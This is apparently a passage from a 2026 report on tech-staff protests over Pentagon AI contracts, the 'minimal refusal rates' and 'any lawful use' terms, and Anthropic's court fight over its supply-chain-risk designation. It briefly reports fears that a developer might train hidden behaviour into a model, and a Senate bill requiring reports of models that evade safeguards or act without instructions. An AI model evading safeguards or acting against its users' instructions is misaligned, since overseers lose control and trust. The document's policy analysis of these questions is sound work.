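Turner spent the next two months trying to keep Google from signing. He doubted that another mass petition would work, and he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned. AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and DeepMind.

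He posted about the issue in an internal discussion channel and wrote privately to those who responded with a heart. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition to Dean. In March, Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, an unusual step for an executive at a rival company.

Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for Google's contracts. It called for a seven-member body, appointed by the chief scientist, to review military deals. Google Cloud would hold two seats, and a review could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose this to all AI staff once a year. Experts in military and surveillance law gave him encouraging comments. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy officials, but Turner never received their assessment.

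Over 600 employees signed another letter to Pichai in late April, asking him to refuse classified AI work. Google signed an agreement for such work anyway. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night.

Turner lost the argument he describes, and his account leaves out what Dean said when they met for lunch. He cannot know what Dean or Hassabis told Pichai in private. Hassabis believed that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis and that it was better to have influence over decisions. Turner replies that this influence had produced no binding limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance. It may have prevented other deals. Turner himself mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

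### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

The 2026 letters had far fewer signatures. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the April letter eventually gathered about a thousand names, compared with thousands in 2018. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many staff had not heard of the letter because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating.

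Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company learned from that episode and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Years of layoffs had made people more cautious about their jobs. Some expected AI to replace engineers, which weakened employees' threats to leave.

Google also had more to lose by giving in to staff than it did in 2018, when it could let the Maven contract expire and keep the rest of its government business. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused similar terms, so Google could lose much more than the contract by refusing. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Managers could therefore say that a refusal would hurt Google without keeping AI off classified networks, although they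 could have made the same argument in 2018, when other companies were willing to take over Maven.

The earlier protest may have made Google less willing to compromise. The New York Times reported in March 2026, in an article Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. The brief that Dean and others signed added to their worry that the company might back out again. Turner thinks these doubts helped to delay the deal. They also gave Google a reason to show that it was dependable, and after the news broke it told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

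The contracts also differed in kind. Maven was a named project with an obvious use, and employees could ask their company to stop working on it. A general agreement covers uses that nobody has specified yet, some of them secret, so staff cannot point to a particular harm. The anonymous researcher worried that people would improve a model without seeing how the military used it.

Protest still changed some things in 2026. After OpenAI's military deal provoked staff dissent and customer boycotts, Altman apologised for rushing into something "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google faced less public anger, and one researcher suspected that people had moved on after the row over OpenAI and come to accept such agreements as normal.

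The 2018 protest also achieved less than it seemed to. It led Google to leave Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. Google dropped its weapons pledge less than seven years after making it.

### Who left

For decades, some people working in AI have moved or resigned over its military ties. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, moved from the United States to Canada in the 1980s partly because he disapproved of military funding for AI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received.

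Turner left Google after it signed its classified deal. In June a Google director quit over the company's Pentagon contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for AI to be used safely in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The BBC found that others had left or were about to, but did not say how many.

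Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned on 20 October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she became increasingly troubled by Project Nimbus and the war in Gaza. Back at work in August 2025, she asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

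News of the Pentagon deal in April 2026 convinced Liguori to resign, and she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She objected to what armies were already doing with AI, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who quit because they fear that it will one day turn against humanity. Her resignation letter also said that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would be a "net evil".

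Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and offers staff safe ways to raise concerns. Liguori described colleagues who feared retaliation and damage to their careers, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC interviews. She had also signed an agreement never to disparage the company. Breese reported that in early November a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This will make it easier for former staff to speak out, but it does not help those who want to object and keep their jobs.

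Some prominent departures do not belong on this list. Dean left Google in August 2026, and Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive at DeepMind that week. Turner welcomed Dean's exit as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information tied it to the Pentagon deal. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) gives other explanations in its title. Lazzaro had the same difficulty with the many people who left OpenAI in 2024, most of whom said only that they wanted new opportunities.

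The people known to have resigned over defence work are a small fraction of the staff at these companies, so their departures alone cannot have changed what the typical employee believes. The departures may have more effect on who speaks up, because Turner and Liguori were among the people who wrote the memos, gathered signatures and asked for meetings. Their former colleagues will have to decide whether to take over that work after watching it fail.

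## What military contracts ask of frontier developers

The classified deals that staff at Google and OpenAI protested in 2026 grew out of four earlier agreements. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would each build AI prototypes for up to $200 million. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself, for combat and intelligence as well as office work.

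The public knew few of the contracts' terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The outlet sued for them under freedom-of-information law with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has posted them online.

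### A ceiling of $200 million

The ceiling is the most the Pentagon expects to pay under an agreement. By March 2026, the Pentagon had committed far less than that to OpenAI. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as an "other transaction" that began on 16 June 2025 with $1,999,998. The Pentagon later raised the recorded value by one dollar and extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

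Such a record may omit payments for classified work, and the other three companies may have received more. But if the figure is roughly right, the money alone gave OpenAI little reason to change its models. The agreement was probably more valuable for the chance to win larger Pentagon contracts.

When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal in June 2025, it mentioned health care for service members, data on military purchasing and cyber defence. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies. The Pentagon's award notice described work in "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

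Under all four agreements, the prototypes are supposed to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Almost any useful product would qualify, since even a program that saves a supply clerk an hour a day has military utility. Like "command and control" in the 1960s, the phrase is too broad to influence developers' work much. The provisions on what the two sides tell each other are more specific and could have more effect.

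### What the companies and the Pentagon share

The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on its AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and what they expect from future ones. The Pentagon hoped this would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

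The test data could influence a model most directly. A military benchmark might, for example, consist of 500 intercepted messages, each with the conclusion that an experienced analyst reached. A developer can run every new version of its model on the set, see where it does badly and write training examples to raise the score. DARPA's annual speech tests influenced researchers similarly in the 1980s. But a benchmark measures only what its makers thought to include. If none of the 500 messages is too ambiguous to interpret, a model can't raise its score by answering that it doesn't know. It is unclear whether the companies use such data for the models they sell to everyone or only for government versions.

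The briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies", so the Pentagon expected them to affect what the companies make and perhaps when they release it. An engineer who hears that an enemy can jam satellite links may put more work into small models that run without a connection. A manager who hears about a new hacking technique may delay a release until a defence exists. Both decisions could be sensible, but the engineers would hear a commander's detailed account of the problem and might never hear from the civilians who live near the targets.

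Engineers and policy staff from all four companies also join officers in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis as a game. An officer might discover that a model ignores conflicting reports, while policy staff might learn how little time an officer has to decide. These lessons should improve the product, but they may also lead the company's staff to see a refusal as the officer does, though no published account of the exercises shows this.

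The companies also influence the Pentagon. Google agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". All four companies agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, because the Pentagon believes they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help it avoid surprises.

Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts contain little evidence and focus on risks that serve their interests, such as an arms race. She wants independent assessments instead. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is similarly concerned about industry leaders who help make policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake.

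Developers have a conflict of interest when they forecast their own models, but the Pentagon has few other people to ask about a model that exists only inside a company. Independent testers could at least check the forecasts later if they had access to the finished model.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the agreements cast doubt on the companies' promises about autonomous weapons, because the companies had already agreed to work on "autonomous systems". That phrase can also cover unarmed vehicles and software agents, so it doesn't prove that anyone agreed to build a weapon that picks its own targets. She has better grounds for her other conclusion, that the companies were working with the military much more closely than outsiders had realised.

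### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003. OpenAI's tasks under this version include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these models as ones designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", but gives no examples of the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

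OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version it had received was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow at some point.

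OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the wording does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Another official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested the file might be a draft but was not sure. He promised to find out how it had got past the Pentagon's checks, then stopped replying.

OpenAI's account is plausible. Government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and the February signature does not show which words were in the version OpenAI accepted. But the Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because a contract that has since been replaced may no longer count as active. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but its text is fully redacted. The final P00003 would show what OpenAI accepted on 6 February, and the redacted section would show what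 replaced it. There is less doubt about what the Pentagon wanted, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause.

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". It could, but a lower refusal rate can also be an improvement. Suppose officers send a model 100 requests. Of these, 88 are proper, such as a medic's question about the effects of nerve gas, and 12 are improper, such as a request to track the organisers of a peaceful protest in Ohio. The original model refuses ten of each kind. The developer then trains three new versions, and each refuses half as many requests as the original.

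| Invented example | Proper requests refused (of 88) | Improper requests refused (of 12) | Improper requests carried out | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Version A | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| Version B | 10 | 0 | 12 | 10% |
| Version C | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10% |

Version A answers the medic and still refuses to track the protesters. Version B is no more useful to the medic and will help with every improper request. A buyer who looks only at the refusal rate cannot tell them apart. Once a developer has removed every mistaken refusal, it can lower the rate further only by having the model carry out more improper requests, and in this example a rate of zero would mean carrying out all 12.

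A contract could avoid the problem by setting a separate goal for each of the two kinds of refusal, but the parties would first have to agree on which requests are proper. If an officer asked a model to choose targets for a drone that will attack without further human approval, the Pentagon might count a refusal as a mistake, since no American law bans such weapons outright, while Anthropic would count it as correct.

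### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out what the Pentagon wanted from AI developers in an AI strategy of 9 January 2026, one of three memoranda he issued that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the memoranda as a wartime-speed agenda. According to a legal analysis on LexBlog, the Pentagon wanted usage policies to impose no limits beyond those in statute. It planned new contract wording that would permit "any lawful use" of a model.

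Under the new term, a military use of a commercial model has to satisfy only the law, whereas before it generally had to satisfy the developer's usage policy as well.

The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI". The Pentagon's 2020 principles include the ability to trace how a system works and switch it off. According to LexBlog, the Pentagon now uses the phrase for models free from "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their answers. In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth said the military would use such models securely and within the law.

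Many of the Pentagon's restraints on AI are its own policies, which the secretary can change without Congress. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the military AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless a statute imposes it. By that account, the board could waive some testing rules, and using AI without those tests would still be lawful.

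### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use" rests on accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress can ban a weapon or a kind of surveillance, and a court martial can try an officer who breaks the law. By contrast, a chief executive answers to a board and shareholders. A military that buys from four developers would also have to follow four sets of rules, and the companies could rewrite them, as Google and OpenAI have done with their public rules. An officer might find out during an operation that a model would not carry out the next step. Hegseth said in the January speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

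Some of the Pentagon's critics share part of this view. Khlaaf told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies had gained power over decisions in warfare that are ultimately a state's responsibility, including which guardrails should constrain the military's use of a model. She criticizes the Pentagon for not meeting that responsibility.

The main objection to the term is that the law leaves gaps. For example, Warren wrote in her July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that it regularly buys huge commercial datasets that include personal information about Americans.

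The second gap has become more important as models have improved. Investigators generally need a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. Analysts who had to read such records by hand could follow only a few people. A model can link millions of records to names, addresses and habits, so this practice can become far more intrusive without any change in the law. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* infers from the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" that it considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. OpenAI came away from its negotiations with the impression that the Pentagon considers it illegal. Both could be right if officials do not count analyzing purchased data as surveillance.

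A promise to use a product only for lawful purposes is also hard to enforce. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues that a customer who has made this promise does not break the contract by doing something that is only arguably illegal. Courts have decided few national security cases, so the legality of many uses is arguable. The Pentagon's lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and people under secret surveillance rarely find out that they have something to challenge.

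Supporters of the term can reply that Congress should close these gaps, and that a company which closes them by contract is making national policy without a vote. But a supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy from someone else or build its own system. The strength of that answer depends on how good the alternatives are. A refusal comes close to a veto if only one company has a model that can do the job, but it is more like an ordinary business decision if five do.

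The Pentagon's argument seems strongest for practices that legislators have debated and chosen to allow. It is weaker for practices that the law does not address because they were not yet possible when Congress last considered the subject.

### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI accepted a version of the term on 27 February 2026, just as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers, reports that observers doubted the safeguards Sam Altman announced, since Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic.

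Under the contract passages published the next day, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the company lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target, so this clause may not rule out much. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it signed, which would be valuable now that President Trump has ordered a new version of the directive. But the published text gives the directive's 2023 date only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence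 about human control gives no date.

OpenAI's first wording on surveillance barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the company announced a stronger rule, which bans intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data that the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. For OpenAI's models, the new rule largely closes the gap that Warren described for purchased data. It still covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and Warren later asked whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance, in which a search for something else turns up Americans' information.

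OpenAI relies at least as much on technical control. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, will not supply models with their "guardrails off", and will not install them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those inside a drone. A drone that must keep fighting after it loses its radio link needs a model on board, so the edge-device rule excludes it. The rule does less to restrict a drone with a working connection, or software in a data centre that draws up target lists.

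The safety software could also conflict with the permission for "all lawful purposes". If OpenAI's classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon's lawyers considered legal, OpenAI could point to its discretion over the software, and the Pentagon could answer that it wasn't getting what it paid for. The published passages do not settle who would prevail. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but in this case the complaint would come from the Pentagon.

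OpenAI also counts its engineers with security clearances as a safeguard. In the version of the contract that The Intercept obtained, these engineers help government staff install and use the system, and OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. An engineer there may well notice misuse that staff in San Francisco could not see. But the officers there will judge the engineer by whether the system works, which makes it awkward to object.

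The February contract also includes a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, though the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. That may be true of technical guardrails, since Anthropic could not monitor or block anything on the Pentagon's classified network. But Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses, while most of the limits OpenAI published refer to the law.

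### Eight suppliers and GenAI.mil

By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said the aim was to "maintain an unfair advantage and achieve absolute decision superiority", according to Warren's letter.

The Pentagon argues that having several suppliers protects it from "vendor lock", in which a customer cannot leave a company because its systems depend on that company's product. This is a normal precaution, but it also weakens each supplier's position in negotiations, because the Pentagon can give the work to another. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies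 narrower wording that it had not offered Anthropic.

Most military staff access these models through GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had planned to offer Claude too, until the dispute with Anthropic.

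All three products are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file handling and custom chatbots for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one of its suggested uses is filling in travel forms. A bank or a hospital would ask for much the same features and similar security. Work like this gives a developer little reason to change its research goals, but it does bring a very large group of users and a reason not to offend the department that employs them.

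### Rules about what a model may say

In a memo dated 20 October 2026, the Pentagon told buyers how to apply President Trump's 2025 order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

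The memo comes with three templates. Offices use the first to choose how much information they need from a supplier. The second lists the documents bidders should provide, and the third contains contract wording. Compliance with the order is mandatory, but offices can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. They can expect more information from a company that built the model than from one that resells it.

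An intelligence analyst would want much of this. A model that doesn't show its uncertainty is dangerous in a crisis, and documents about how a developer trained its model would help address the Pentagon's complaint that it is buying a black box. "Ideological" is harder to define. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example, but in the January strategy the Pentagon grouped ideological tuning with usage policies as obstacles to responsible AI. An official who thinks that way might treat a refusal to help choose targets as ideology, while the developer regards it as safety.

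The order covers every federal agency, so a developer that sold only to civilian departments would face the same demand. But a company that wants the Pentagon's business has more to lose by failing the test. If it finds separate versions too expensive, it may change the model that everyone uses.

Congress could use the same purchasing power to ask for stronger safety practices. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. Contractors would have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, report serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days, and certify every 90 days that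 their information was still accurate.

These rules would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Whether OpenAI's 2025 agreement qualified would depend on whether the Pentagon counted its $200 million ceiling or the $2 million listed in the contract database.

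## What happened when a developer refused: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept the "any lawful use" term. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By March 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

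### The February deadline

From December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, traded emails and draft contract wording. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on practical grounds, because he did not think Claude was reliable enough yet and a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. According to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

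Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", did not say the model was unsafe, and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

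The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep using, while the second implied that it was too important to lose. A buyer could believe both about a product it depends on and cannot control, but making both threats later hurt the government in court.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

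Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contracts.

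### The Pentagon's fear of dependence

A military that builds one company's AI model into its intelligence and planning software has to keep trusting that company, because the model goes out of date within months and the company decides how each new version will behave. By contrast, an army that buys a rifle can keep using it whatever the manufacturer later decides.

Michael gave two reasons for no longer trusting Anthropic. He said that at a meeting on 4 December the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and he took the questioning as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Press reports connected this episode with the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president,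 Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The telephone call is more awkward for Anthropic because, although an exception is more flexible than a flat ban, an officer with minutes to act would need a company's permission for something the law allows.

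The government's technical case changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about updates, and the government eventually stopped claiming that the company could reach a model already in use. It still feared that Anthropic would train hidden behaviour into the next version. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also told judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported.

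In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, its lawyer Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

These are good reasons not to depend on one supplier, and they could justify dropping one whose terms the military dislikes. Anthropic did not contest the Pentagon's right to do either. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges that if the government did not trust the model, it could simply stop buying it. The Pentagon answered that ending its own purchases would not remove Claude from what other contractors build for the military, and that it had to act quickly.

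### Judge Lin's rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of these laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded company go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under that act there. Its other case, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252, an older procurement law.

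Lin blocked all three measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same actions without those statements. It argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment of risk.

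Lin did not believe this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

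She also found that Anthropic did not fit the older law, Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as describing covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She doubted that officials really saw the company as a saboteur, because contract talks continued after the designation and the government later showed interest in Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

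The Pentagon had skipped several steps as well. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude.

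The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran had begun the day after Hegseth's announcement.

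The D.C. Circuit issued the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny quotes the main passages of both opinions.

Katsas began with the 2018 law's definition of risk, under which a risk can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and thereby "deny" its use to the customer. He held that the definition does not require a bad motive. The court did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

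He then responded to Anthropic's point that it has no way to switch Claude off. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, he wrote, and the Pentagon could not escape that influence by keeping an old model forever, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a complete ban, reasoning that a milder measure would have required the Pentagon to examine every possible use of Claude by each of its main contractors, which would have added delay and uncertainty. The judges found that the Pentagon could impose the ban without warning and hold a hearing afterwards because it needed to move quickly. They concluded that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference, since the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider.

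Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it favours regulation of AI.

Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate", which the law lists alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read the word in light of those terms and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

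The statutory text partly supports each side. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", which supports the majority's view of who can pose a risk. The change does less to settle what that person has to do, because both laws list the disputed conduct alongside sabotage. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

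The majority's reading could also cover much ordinary safety work. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a customer who wanted those requests answered could say that the developer had manipulated the product to deny its function. The Pentagon would still have to find a risk to national security, but judges rarely overrule such a finding.

### Why the courts reached different results

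The two laws account for part of the difference. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The Pentagon had argued much the same to the appeals court in early September, calling the designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael announced at about the same time that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. He was right, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

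The constitutional questions did not depend on which law Hegseth had used, but the judges disagreed about the facts relevant to them. Both courts examined Michael's memo, in which he complained about Anthropic's refusal and about the publicity. Lin thought the government had gone beyond a contract dispute and punished Anthropic because of the publicity. Katsas thought the refusal was enough to explain the government's action. Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, whose insults ("Leftwing nut jobs", "arrogance and betrayal") are strong evidence of motive, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion.

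Lin and the majority also assessed the danger of future versions differently. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every new Claude model and decides when to install it, so it had time to hear Anthropic's side first. The majority worried more about what the tests might miss. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

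### The request for a rehearing

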